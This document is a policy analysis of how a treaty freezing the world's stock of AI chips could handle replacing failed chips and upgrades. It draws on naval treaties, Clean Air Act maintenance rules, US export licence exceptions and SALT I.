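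Retirements suggest that GPUs have fairly long lives. According to the blog post *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft's Azure cloud retired three early GPU models seven to nine years after their launch and scheduled the V100 to retire about 7.5 years after its own. Microsoft presumably bought many of those chips well after launch, so individual ones may have served for less time. theCUBE Research expects today's training chips to move to other kinds of work as they age. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) raises the possibility that extreme heat makes GPUs wear out faster.

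Burry's argument depends on new chips arriving every two or three years and undercutting the old ones. If a treaty let in very few new chips, the old ones would stay competitive for longer. Accounting lives are therefore a poor basis for a replacement allowance. An allowance based on a six-year life would let owners replace a sixth of the stock every year, and one based on a three-year life would let them replace a third, although most of the chips would still work.

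### How fast an unreplaced stock runs down

If nobody replaces anything, and a constant fraction f of the remaining chips dies each year, the stock after t years is:

S(t) = S(0)(1 − f)^t

For the example site, S(0) is 10,000.

| Annual loss (f) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,800 | 9,412 | 9,039 | 8,171 | 34 years |
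| 5% | 9,500 | 8,574 | 7,738 | 5,987 | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 9,100 | 7,536 | 6,240 | 3,894 | 7.3 years |

The 9 per cent row is a pessimistic case because it counts every GPU or memory interruption in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip.

A constant f means that a chip has the same chance of failing at every age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard drives, explains that the rate can instead fall with age if weak units fail early, or rise if units wear out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats random chip faults as roughly constant after the early failures, but pumps, bearings and capacitors as parts that wear out. It adds that equipment installed all at once can wear out at the same time. A site that bought its chips in a single year might follow the 2 per cent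 row for some time and then fall well below it.

### Setting the quota

To hold the site at 10,000 chips, a freeze has to let in f × 10,000 a year, which is 200 at a loss rate of 2 per cent, 500 at 5 per cent and 900 at 9 per cent. Negotiators would have to choose a quota before they knew f. If the quota is a fraction q of the original stock, then:

S(t + 1) = (1 − f)S(t) + qS(0)

The stock stays constant if q equals f. Otherwise it drifts towards (q/f) × S(0).

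Suppose negotiators use the Llama 3 figures to set the annual replacement allowance at 9 per cent, but the true loss is 2 per cent. The 10,000-chip site receives 900 new chips a year and at first loses only 200. It has 10,700 chips after one year and 13,363 after five, and in the long run it would approach 45,000. If the new chips are two and a half times as fast as H100s, the site's capacity after five years is about 19,800 H100-equivalents, almost double the baseline. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the same error would add 1.4 million in the first year even if the new chips were no faster, which is more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

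Chip owners have the best data on failures and would gain from overstating them. A safer rule is to release a new chip only in exchange for a failed one, so that nobody has to estimate the failure rate f in advance. This requires proof that the old chip has failed. The rule also gives owners a reason to break working H100s if the replacements are better, so a new chip should add no more capacity than the old one provided.

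### Allowing no replacement at all

The simplest freeze would let in no new AI chips. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a chip had failed, and any AI chip made after the baseline date would be evidence of a violation. Chipmakers would lose most of their reason to design faster models. The shrinking stock would also offset some of the growth in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and software. At a loss rate of 2 per cent a year, the example site would have only 6 per cent fewer chips after three years.

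Failures would harm some owners more than others. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs to cover for those out of service. A big company could draw on such reserves for years, while a hospital with one server might lose its service in an afternoon. Owners could sell each other chips from within the baseline, which would help the hospital if it could afford them. But if losses were 9 per cent a year, even the 10,000-chip site would have only 62 per cent of its capacity left after five years, and governments would face heavy pressure to grant exemptions.

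A total ban also makes cheating more attractive. An operator that cannot legally replace a failed chip has a reason to buy a smuggled one, and could install it under the failed chip's serial number. Letting operators exchange failed chips for new ones would give them a reason to hand the failed ones in. Hidden stocks would also matter more as the declared stock shrank. One million undeclared chips equal about 5 per cent of a declared stock of 19 million. If the declared chips failed at 5 per cent a year while the hidden ones sat unused, that figure would rise to about 9 per cent after ten years.

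A ban on replacement would probably do little harm in a freeze of two or three years and avoid many arguments. If the freeze is meant to last a decade or more, letting owners exchange dead chips for new ones looks like the better rule, because it keeps services running and gives owners a reason to report their losses.

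## What counts as replacement

When an owner hands in a dead chip and receives a new one, the exchange is a replacement only if the counted stock is no larger afterwards. That takes four conditions:

1. Something leaves the baseline.
2. What enters is no more capable than what left.
3. The two events happen close together.
4. The removed item cannot return to use, at that site or anywhere else.

The first condition is harder to apply than it sounds because a chip that stops working may run again later. Most of the failures in Lablup's cluster needed only a restart or a reset. If a fault alone entitled an owner to a new chip, the owner of the example site could collect new chips for H100s that technicians later revived. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. A site with 9,800 working H100s and 200 dead ones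 in storage would still have 10,000 on its register and could not add more.

The condition on capability needs a unit. In H100-equivalents, a chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 takes the place of two and a half dead ones. (SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, raised the same question for missiles.)

Replacement chips can come too early or too late. If a new chip arrives early, it may run alongside the old one. If owners can wait as long as they like, they can save up vacancies. At a loss rate of 2 per cent a year, the example site would have 961 empty places after five years. It could fill them all in one month without exceeding its ceiling, but if every owner in the world did this, 1.9 million H100-equivalents would come into use almost at once, and somebody would have had to stockpile them beforehand.

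The last condition exists because a chip that one owner has finished with is often good enough for another. Scher and colleagues therefore also ban salvaging or reselling parts from decommissioned chips, unless the treaty's technical body allows it.

### Four rules for the same dead chips

Suppose again that 500 of the example site's H100s fail in a year, and that makers sell only the newer model, which is two and a half times as fast. Negotiators could choose among four rules.

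| Rule | What the site may install | Capacity afterwards, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Up to 500 H100s, if any are for sale | 9,500 to 10,000 |
| Same capacity | 200 newer chips | 10,000 |
| One for one | 500 newer chips | 10,750 |
| Pooled allowance of 2 per cent a year | 80 newer chips | 9,700 |

A rule that chips may only be replaced with the same model is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare labels. It works until the maker ends production of that model. After that, owners could buy used H100s from each other, which would keep some sites full while the total number of chips shrank. A treaty could also provide for continued production of the old model. At an annual loss rate of 2 per cent, a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would need 400,000 replacements a year, which might be a large enough order to keep an old production line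 open.

One-for-one exchange always gives the owner a replacement chip, but each replacement is better than the last, so the owner's computing capacity grows. The rule is acceptable in a short freeze or while the same model is still on sale.

Matching capacity solves the problem of discontinued models for large sites but not for small ones. If 2 per cent of chips fail each year, a hospital with one server of eight H100s can expect a failure about every six years. It would wait about 16 years for the two and a half failures that entitle it to one newer chip.

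A pooled allowance would spare the hospital that wait. A government would release a fixed amount of new capacity each year, and owners would draw on it without matching each purchase to a failed chip. The allowance would not depend on failures, so in a year without any, the example site would grow to 10,200 H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a power of this kind. Its governing council may limit the yearly production of AI chips to an amount that covers the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". Because it includes expansion, this allowance would not keep the stock constant.

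The best rule for a long freeze is probably a system of tradable credits. When inspectors certify the destruction of an H100, its owner receives a credit for one H100-equivalent, which the owner can use or sell. A hospital that gives up one H100 could use its own credit, buy another one and a half, and install a newer chip worth 2.5 H100-equivalents the same month. New capacity could then never exceed the capacity destroyed. The credits should expire after a year or two, so that nobody can save up enough for a sudden expansion.

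### Battleships and their successors

The naval powers of the 1920s also had to allow for new models, because none wanted to replace an old battleship with an identical one. The Washington Naval Treaty, published in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), listed by name the 70 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that five countries could keep, and banned new ones except as replacements. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each country's replacement fleet at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

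A navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and lay down the successor's keel after 17. A ten-year building holiday from November 1921 also applied to most ships. If a ship sank by accident, the navy could replace it immediately, but this counted as an early use of the ordinary right to replace it.

Two early exchanges show why the negotiators counted tons as well as ships. The United States could finish two ships of 32,600 tons each if it scrapped two of 20,000 tons each, a one-for-one replacement that made the pair 63 per cent heavier. Britain could build two ships of up to 35,000 tons each but had to scrap four older ones totaling 91,500 tons, so its fleet shrank by at least 21,500 tons. A chip treaty that matched capacity would produce exchanges like Britain's, with fewer and better machines.

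#### When the replacement arrives first

The treaty allowed the old ship and its replacement to overlap. A navy had to start disabling the old ship by the day its successor was complete, finish within six months, and sink the ship or break it up within 18 months. It could also keep one disabled ship at a time as a target. Disabling meant removing the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and wireless, along with either the side armour or the engines. If the shipyard fell behind, the navy still had to begin disabling the old ship four years after laying the new keel.

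A six-month overlap would be far too long for chips. If the owner of the example site replaced a sixth of its chips each year and ran every old chip alongside its successor for six months, about 830 extra chips would be running at any time. A 14-day overlap would reduce that to about 64. A navy needed the overlap to avoid a gap in its defences, but a technician can exchange a chip in an afternoon.

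Operators have good reason to want new chips on site early, because delivery can take months. The new chips could arrive under seal, and an inspector could unseal them once the old ones were out of the racks. Scher and colleagues propose that countries give at least 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, which is enough time to arrange the inspector's visit. The old chips could then wait under seal for destruction. This would keep the naval treaty's distinction between disabling a machine, which has to happen at once, and scrapping it, which can happen later.

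#### When the old chip goes abroad

Under the naval treaty, no country could sell or give away a warship that might join a foreign navy. A chip treaty needs a similar rule. If the example site sells a working H100 to a company abroad and installs a new chip in its place, the site's capacity stays the same, but the world's grows by one H100-equivalent.

A total ban on such sales would be stricter than necessary. Suppose the foreign company belongs to the agreement and has just destroyed a dead H100, leaving a vacancy that the second-hand chip fills. Across the two sites, one chip has died and one new chip has entered, so the total is unchanged. A working chip should therefore be able to leave a baseline either by certified destruction or by moving into a vacancy on another declared register. A buyer outside the agreement has no register, so a sale to one would always count as expansion.

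#### Where the naval likeness fails

The treaty required each government to tell the others which ship it was replacing, when it laid the new keel, and how large the new ship would be, but its text contains no inspections. Reporting without inspections could work for 70 ships that took years to build in yards open to view, but it would not work for 20 million chips, since a few dozen fit in a suitcase.

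An age rule would also work badly for AI chips. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the computing power in a baseline set at the end of that year would reach any given age within the same 12 months. If owners could replace chips at six years, they could order more than 13 million H100-equivalents in 2031 and very few in 2032. The naval negotiators avoided such a rush with tables setting out how many ships each country would scrap and replace each year.

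In 1930, the same powers agreed not to lay down any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty made an exception for ships lost by accident, and it still let France and Italy build the tonnage due to them from 1927 and 1929. For those six years, most of the parties could no longer replace a ship because of its age, only because it had been lost by accident. This is the best naval precedent for a chip freeze that allows only failed chips to be replaced.

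The treaty also let a navy add up to 3,000 tons to each ship that stayed in service, to protect it against attack from the air or from submarines with thicker decks or with bulges along the hull to absorb torpedoes. The navy could not alter the side armour or the main guns, except under special terms for France and Italy and for one British ship whose refit had already begun. If the United States had used the full allowance on all 18 of its ships, it would have added 54,000 tons, more than the weight of any single ship in the world's fleets.

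The equivalent rule for a data centre would let owners add tamper sensors, fire protection or leak detectors without using up any of their allowance. But the line between protection and power is less clear for chips than for warships, because better cooling can let a hot chip run closer to its rated speed, whereas a bulge added no firepower to a ship.

### Power plants and the meaning of "routine"

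The Washington treaty also froze naval bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific, with a much vaguer test for replacement. Countries could not increase their facilities, but they could replace worn-out equipment as was "customary in naval and military establishments in time of peace". That left the parties to argue about what was customary. American regulators have argued for decades over a similar question about power plants.

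The Clean Air Act requires a permit, and often new pollution controls, when a plant's owner makes a "modification". The Act defines this as any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases the plant's emissions of an air pollutant or adds a new one. From the start, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement. It decides case by case whether work qualifies, weighing the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost.

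Lawyers call these the WEPCO factors, after the Wisconsin Electric Power Company, which wanted to extend the life of its old coal plant at Port Washington. In *Applicability of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and New Source Performance Standards*, Clay (1988) ruled on EPA's behalf that the project fell outside the exemption. EPA later confirmed this, noting that the company would be replacing steam drums, air heaters and other major components that the plant needed to keep operating. In January 1990, a federal appeals court agreed that the work was not routine. Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990), mentions the project's purpose and its $70.5 million cost.

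#### Renewing everything in six years

Suppose the owner of the example site replaces a sixth of its chips every year. Each year's work looks routine, because it is regular, it affects a minority of the chips, and other data centres do the same. But after six years the owner has replaced every chip and extended the life of the whole site, which closely resembles the Port Washington case. The WEPCO factors could support classing the work as routine or as non-routine, depending on whether inspectors judged one year or all six.

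Under a ceiling on capacity, replacing all of the site's original chips is not expansion if each new batch adds no more capacity than the batch it replaces, because the site still has at most 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end. The baseline is a quantity of capacity, and serial numbers are only a means of checking it.

It matters where the old chips went. In the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the owners replace the ship plank by plank. Thomas Hobbes added a person who collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Similarly, an owner who replaced 10,000 H100s over six years and kept the old ones could equip a second data centre with those that still worked.

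#### The 20 per cent test

Power companies disliked having to guess how EPA would weigh five factors, and in 2003 the agency offered them a fixed rule. A company could replace components without a permit if the new ones were identical or did the same job, cost no more than 20 per cent of the replacement value of the whole process unit, and did not change the unit's basic design parameters. It could use this exemption even if emissions rose as a result.

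The rule never took effect. A court suspended it in December 2003, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges relied on the word "any" in Congress's phrase "any physical change". Everybody agreed that replacing equipment was a physical change in the ordinary sense, and Congress's only limit was that the change must increase emissions. EPA therefore could not exempt a class of replacements that did increase them. The judges added that, under EPA's reading, a law meant to limit air pollution would strangely let plants pollute significantly more without any review. In April 2007 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to hear the case, as eNewsUSA reported in *Supreme Court Denies Hearing Air Equipment Replacement Case* (2007).

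A cost test would be even less suitable for chips. The example site's H100s were worth about $310 million in 2025, so 20 per cent is $62 million, or 2,000 chips. If a treaty applied the test project by project, five projects could replace every chip at the site. If the newer chips cost the same as H100s, the first project alone would raise the site's capacity to 13,000 H100-equivalents. The condition about basic design parameters might prevent this, but only if those parameters included computing speed. In that case, the limit on speed would prevent the increase, and the cost test would add very little.

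The ruling supports a treaty that defines expansion by its result. If any increase in counted capacity is expansion, inspectors do not have to decide whether the work was routine. The ruling also suggests that negotiators should write any exemption into the treaty, because an agency that adds one later may lose in court.

A chip treaty might include one small exemption. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that regulators have some power to overlook trivial matters. The treaty could let a hospital with eight H100s replace one dead chip with one newer chip, even though this would add 1.5 H100-equivalents. If 10,000 small owners each did this once, they would add 15,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1 per cent of the world's stock. The exemption would have to be limited to one use per owner, because eight such replacements would bring the hospital's server to 20 H100-equivalents, enough to require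 monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

#### What a plant could emit and what it does emit

Expansion is measured differently for AI hardware than for power plants. To know whether a repair increases a plant's emissions, EPA has to predict how much the owner will run the plant afterwards. At Port Washington, the agency used the plant's potential to emit, which assumes that it runs at full capacity all the time, and in 1990 the court rejected this calculation for one of the two permit programmes involved. A cap in H100-equivalents applies to potential computing power, which inspectors can calculate from the list of chips without predicting how much they will be used.

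The disadvantage is that a site can do more work without any change in its rated capacity. Ohio Edison spent about $136.4 million on replacing old components in the generating units of one power plant, largely to prevent breakdowns. According to the ruling reproduced by Environmental Law Reporter (2011), the units then ran more, produced more and so polluted more. The same can happen with chips. If 5 per cent of the example site's H100s are out of service at any time and new equipment reduces that to 1 per cent, the site does 4 per cent more computing with the same 10,000 H100-equivalents. The parties to a stock cap have to accept this, because measuring use instead would make it a different kind of agreement.

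#### Does the reason for removal matter?

Purpose is one of the WEPCO factors, but none of the four conditions depends on why a chip was removed. If the new chips add no capacity and inspectors see the old ones destroyed, an owner who scraps working H100s gets lower electricity bills and perhaps fewer breakdowns, but the stock stays the same size. Inspectors also would not have to determine whether a chip reported as failed has really failed, which is the hardest technical question.

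The argument for requiring that a chip fail before it is replaced is that this would keep the chip industry smaller. If owners renewed a sixth of the world's stock each year, chipmakers would supply about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. Replacing only failures, at 2 per cent a year, would take 400,000. The larger industry would be a greater danger if a country attempted breakout, meaning that it left the agreement and reached the forbidden result before others could respond. Scher and colleagues give this danger as the reason for letting their council limit chip production.

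A production limit would deal with that danger more directly than tests on individual chips. If factories may supply only 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, owners can decide whether to use them to replace dead chips or old ones. A cloud company that wants to cut its power bill might then outbid the hospital, so governments would probably need to reserve part of the supply for replacing failed chips.

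### Spare parts for exported chips

The United States already applies a replacement rule to AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to many countries, including China, unless a "licence exception" applies. The exception known as RPL covers replacement parts and equipment, and is one of the few that exporters can use for advanced AI chips, according to *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

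Under eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, as it stood in August 2026, an exporter may send a part only to replace another, one for one, in equipment that reached its owner lawfully. The equipment must need the part for immediate repair, and the new part may not improve the equipment's accuracy, capability, performance or productivity. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly. The exception does not allow anyone to build up a stock of spares abroad, although an exporter can top up spares that the government authorised with the original equipment.

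This precedent includes all four conditions in some form, which makes it the closest of the three. It shows that a government can write them into a working regulation for the same chips a freeze would cover. It also shows that officials can define "no more capable" broadly. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, but its extra memory would probably count as improved performance.

The RPL exception does not help when the old model goes out of production. A replacement chip that is two and a half times as fast improves the server, so the exporter cannot use RPL and has to apply for a licence, which the export authority can refuse. The parties to a freeze, however, would be limiting themselves, and they are unlikely to accept a rule under which their own hospitals lose capacity whenever Nvidia discontinues a product.

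Enforcement is also much lighter than a treaty would need. Exporters decide for themselves whether a shipment qualifies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, reports in *How to Use License Exception RPL* that it receives hundreds of licence applications a year to service and replace items such as valves and pumps. It reminds exporters that they don't need a licence if the exception applies. For explosives detectors, concealed-object detectors and certain military goods, exporters must keep a record certifying that the old item was destroyed or returned, but this requirement does not name AI chips.

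One feature might be worth copying. For customers in many of the countries concerned, an exporter that replaces a whole defective machine must do so free of charge, apart from transport and labour. This gives the exporter a strong reason to check that the old machine is really faulty. Under a freeze, makers would normally be paid for each new chip, so they would have little reason to question a customer's claim.

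#### One dead board in a rack

The export rule distinguishes between a part and the machine it belongs to. A circuit board with its components counts as a part, but a major subsystem made of several such assemblies does not. An exporter may replace a worn part, but may replace a whole machine only if it is defective or the customer cannot use it for some reason other than normal wear, such as a wrong delivery. An owner could therefore keep an old server running for years by replacing its boards, but could not get a new server when the old one wore out.

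AI hardware increasingly comes in large units. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 chips that work together. Suppose the maker sells the rack only as a whole, a board with four chips fails, and the owner wants a new rack. An exporter might argue that the old rack is defective equipment that qualifies for replacement under RPL, but then the whole rack would have to be returned or destroyed, including its 68 working chips. If the owner kept those 68 and installed the new rack anyway, the site would have expanded by 68 chips after only four had failed.

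A treaty could require makers to sell boards separately, which is the simplest solution if the maker is willing and still produces them. Otherwise, the owner needs a spares pool, a counted and sealed reserve of chips for replacing failed ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar arrangement for failed centrifuges. The 68 chips from the old rack would supply 17 boards. A site with 10,000 chips and an annual loss rate of 2 per cent has about 200 failures a year. If each failure disables a different board, 17 boards last about a month. For the pool to last longer, the maker would have to repair the failed boards and return them to it.

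The size of the pool matters more than its source. If every owner could hold a year's worth of spares on top of its baseline, there would be 400,000 H100-equivalents under seal worldwide, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. A government that broke the seals could have them running within weeks. Keeping the pool inside the baseline avoids this. The owner would set aside one existing rack and take boards from it as others fail. That would idle 72 chips out of 10,000, or 0.7 per cent of the site. Lablup already kept almost 5 per cent of its servers as spares, although no treaty required it.

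## Upgrades: when a newer chip adds capacity

An upgrade is a change that makes counted equipment, or its replacement, more capable than the recorded baseline. America's licence exception for spare parts forbids any improvement in the repaired machine, but a freeze would probably have to allow some upgrades. Whether an upgrade also counts as expansion depends on the unit the treaty uses to measure capability.

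### Ten thousand H100s for B200s

Suppose the owner of the example site wants to replace all 10,000 H100s with B200s. The makers' speed figures need some care. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. For a board of eight B200s, Nvidia gives 36,000 trillion, or 4,500 trillion per chip. Both figures assume sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Without it, the speeds fall to 989 and 2,250 trillion, so a B200 is 2.275 times as fast as an H100. (Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5 fits a version of the B200 that runs at 1,200 watts, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists at 2,500 trillion.)

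A treaty has to rate both chips the same way, either with sparsity or without it. If the owner declared the H100s with sparsity and the B200s without it, the owner could install 8,795 B200s without exceeding the declared capacity, and the site's real capacity would double.

With consistent figures, the exchange works out as follows.

| What the treaty holds constant | One H100 | One B200 | B200s allowed | Site's capacity, in H100-equivalents |
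|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 22,750 |
| Power, chips alone | 700 watts | 1,000 watts | 7,000 | 15,925 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 180 gigabytes | 4,444 | 10,110 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 36,000 | 4,395 | 9,999 |

The same exchange therefore more than doubles the site's capacity, raises it by about 60 per cent or leaves it almost unchanged. The reason is that chip designers don't improve every feature at the same pace:

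capacity after ÷ capacity before = gain in speed per chip ÷ gain per chip in the treaty's unit

A B200 is 2.275 times as fast as an H100 but uses 1.43 times the power, so it is about 1.6 times as fast per watt. The proportional increase in memory happens to be almost the same as the increase in speed, so for this pair of chips a memory cap gives nearly the same answer as a TPP cap.

Power figures also vary by source. Under Epoch AI's estimates, which include supporting equipment, the site could hold about 7,080 B200s, close to the number in the table. *NVIDIA B200*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a lower all-in power for the B200, roughly 1,700 watts. An owner who combined that figure with Epoch AI's H100 estimate could install 8,658 B200s and almost double the site's capacity.

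An old American export rule shows how a reasonable unit of measurement can become a bad one as chips change. In 2006, officials replaced their formula for measuring computer performance because calculations on short numbers had inflated the scores. The new formula, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), relied on double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers. That suited the supercomputers of the time, but AI chips mostly work on much shorter numbers, and Nvidia's double-precision speeds have fallen from up to 67 trillion operations per second on an H100 to 37 trillion on a B200. A freeze on double-precision speed would therefore let the site install 18,108 B200s, with four times its original AI capacity.

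### Six changes that leave the chip count alone

An owner can also improve one feature at a time, with 10,000 chips in the building before and after. The table shows which of these changes a TPP cap would catch. (Better software can make the same hardware more productive without changing any of these figures, and a switch to inference-only chips changes what the hardware can do as well as how much.)

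| Change | Does a TPP cap catch it? | Second limit that would |
|---|---|---|
| More or faster memory | No | Total memory size and bandwidth |
| Faster links between chips | No | Link speed per chip, plus a declared network plan |
| Lower-precision number formats | No | Operations per second in the fastest format |
| Higher clock speed | Only if the treaty rates chips at their highest setting | Power drawn by the computing equipment |
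| Better cooling | No | Power drawn by the computing equipment |
| Firmware that unlocks dormant capacity | Only if inspectors rate or test the unlocked chip | Approved firmware and repeat tests |

#### Memory and links

A cap on TPP does not prevent replacing H100s with H200s, because Nvidia (2023) rates both chips at the same 16-bit speed. But the H200 has larger and faster memory, according to Lockwood.

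American regulators have already added a second limit of the kind that would catch this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply, case by case, to sell chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory. A tariff announced the same week uses narrower ranges. According to JD Supra, one of its two bands covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000. The H200 falls within that band. The H100 has a TPP in the same range, but its bandwidth of 3,350 is too low.

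If a freeze held the site's total memory bandwidth at the H100 level, the owner could install only about 6,700 to 7,400 H200s. That would cut the site's arithmetic speed by at least a quarter, so the owner would probably choose the H200 only for work that depends heavily on memory.

Faster links between chips help most in training. Each B200 can exchange 1,800 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, twice as much as an H100. The 2026 export rule requires applicants to declare this figure but sets no limit on it. A freeze could set a limit, which would apply to new chip models with faster links. It would not apply to new switches and cables between servers, so inspectors would also need a plan of the site's network.

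#### Shorter numbers

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a B200's TPP is 36,000 whether it does 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits or 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, and its fastest speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

If the owner installed the 4,395 B200s that a TPP cap allows and ran a model in 4-bit numbers, the chips would do twice as many operations per second as the original 10,000 H100s did at 8 bits. This matters especially for inference. SemiAnalysis reports that leading open models now come in 4-bit versions that are about as accurate as the 8-bit ones and get nearly twice the output from each chip.

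A limit on operations per second, whatever the length of the numbers, would close this gap. But it would allow only 2,198 B200s, which would halve the site's capacity at 16 bits. Negotiators might reasonably accept the gain in inference, especially if the freeze is mainly meant to slow the training of new models.

#### Clock speed and cooling

A chip's clock sets how many steps the chip takes each second, and a faster clock needs more power. According to Lockwood's figures, raising the B200's power from 1,000 to 1,200 watts increases its speed by 11 per cent. If the owner found a way to run all 4,395 B200s at 1,200 watts, the site would have about 11,100 H100-equivalents. A treaty could prevent this by rating every chip at the highest speed that any version of it reaches. Each B200 would then be rated at a TPP of 40,000, and the site could install 3,956 of them.

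The same rule should apply to the baseline, because owners can also adjust the H100's power. If one company declared its chips at a reduced setting and another at the full 700 watts, identical halls would get different ceilings.

Better cooling doesn't change a chip's rated speed, but a chip that heat has held 10 per cent below its rating does 11 per cent more work once it can run at full speed. Inspectors could see this in the power readings if they metered the computing equipment separately. The meter for the whole building might show a fall, because an efficient new cooling system can save more electricity than the extra amount the faster chips use.

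#### Locked capacity

Chips often contain more circuits than they use. According to Lockwood's notes, the B200 has 160 processing blocks, of which 148 are active. If firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) could switch on the other 12, the chip would have 8 per cent more active blocks. Makers usually disable such blocks permanently, so this is a minor worry.

Chips deliberately slowed by their maker are a bigger problem. Nvidia could sell a B200 locked to the speed of an H100, which would let a hospital replace a single chip without exceeding its ceiling. But if the example site bought 10,000 of them and somebody broke the locks, its capacity would immediately rise to 22,750 H100-equivalents. A treaty should probably count locked chips at their full speed, with an exception for very small owners.

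The 2026 export rule is a partial model for checking locks. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. However, the laboratory tests the chips before export, so it can't detect firmware installed afterwards. Inspectors under a freeze would have to repeat the tests in the data centre.

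#### Many small chips

All of these limits would apply to the site's total. A limit on each chip would be easier to get round, as American officials found with their early export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a limit on performance density, a chip's TPP relative to its size, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. A freeze that adds up the TPP of every chip doesn't need this limit unless it exempts weak chips. If it ignored chips below a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold in the 2023 rule, an owner could add any number of chips rated at 4,700, and four of them would have a higher total TPP than an H100.

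### Larger missiles in the same silos

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a freeze that counted missile launchers. Their Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, banned both from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. According to the text in NTI's *SALT I*, they could finish launchers already under construction, and modernise and replace both launchers and missiles.

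The agreement used an exchange rule for submarines. The Soviet Union could increase its submarine missile launchers from 740 to 950 only by giving up one older launcher for each one it added. It had to start dismantling the older launchers when the replacement submarine began sea trials.

Launchers were a convenient unit to count because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, satellites rather than inspectors on the ground checked compliance. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't easily measure the missile inside.

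The negotiators knew that a better missile could go into an old silo, and they wrote two rules to limit this. The first barred both sides from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains that this stopped the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, then the largest in its arsenal. The second barred both sides from "significantly" increasing the dimensions of silos during modernisation, which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent.

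However, the agreement never defined a heavy missile. The American delegation wanted a definition, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the day of the signing, the Americans announced that they would treat any missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet side did not adopt this unilateral statement.

The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, a considerably larger missile than the SS-11 it replaced, into converted SS-11 silos. American critics called this a violation. They had a good case under the American definition, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that definition, and a larger missile could fit without breaking the limit on silo dimensions if it used the space more efficiently.

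The rule on dimensions was ambiguous too. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so increasing only its diameter by 15 per cent adds 32 per cent to its volume (1.15² = 1.32), while increasing both diameter and depth by 15 per cent adds 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52). The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never came into force, resolved this by limiting the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent and letting each side decide how to divide it between diameter and depth (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

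Even counting silos was difficult. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the building of special-purpose silos for launch control among the alleged Soviet breaches of the ban on new launchers. The Americans had to know what the new silos were for before they could judge that complaint.

The United States also expanded its capacity within existing launchers by fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile. The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, so each launcher could threaten more targets while the launcher count stayed the same. In later talks, the two sides agreed on a framework that, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which no more than 1,320 could be systems with multiple warheads. They took longer to define a heavy missile, which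 the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed as an unresolved issue in November 1975.

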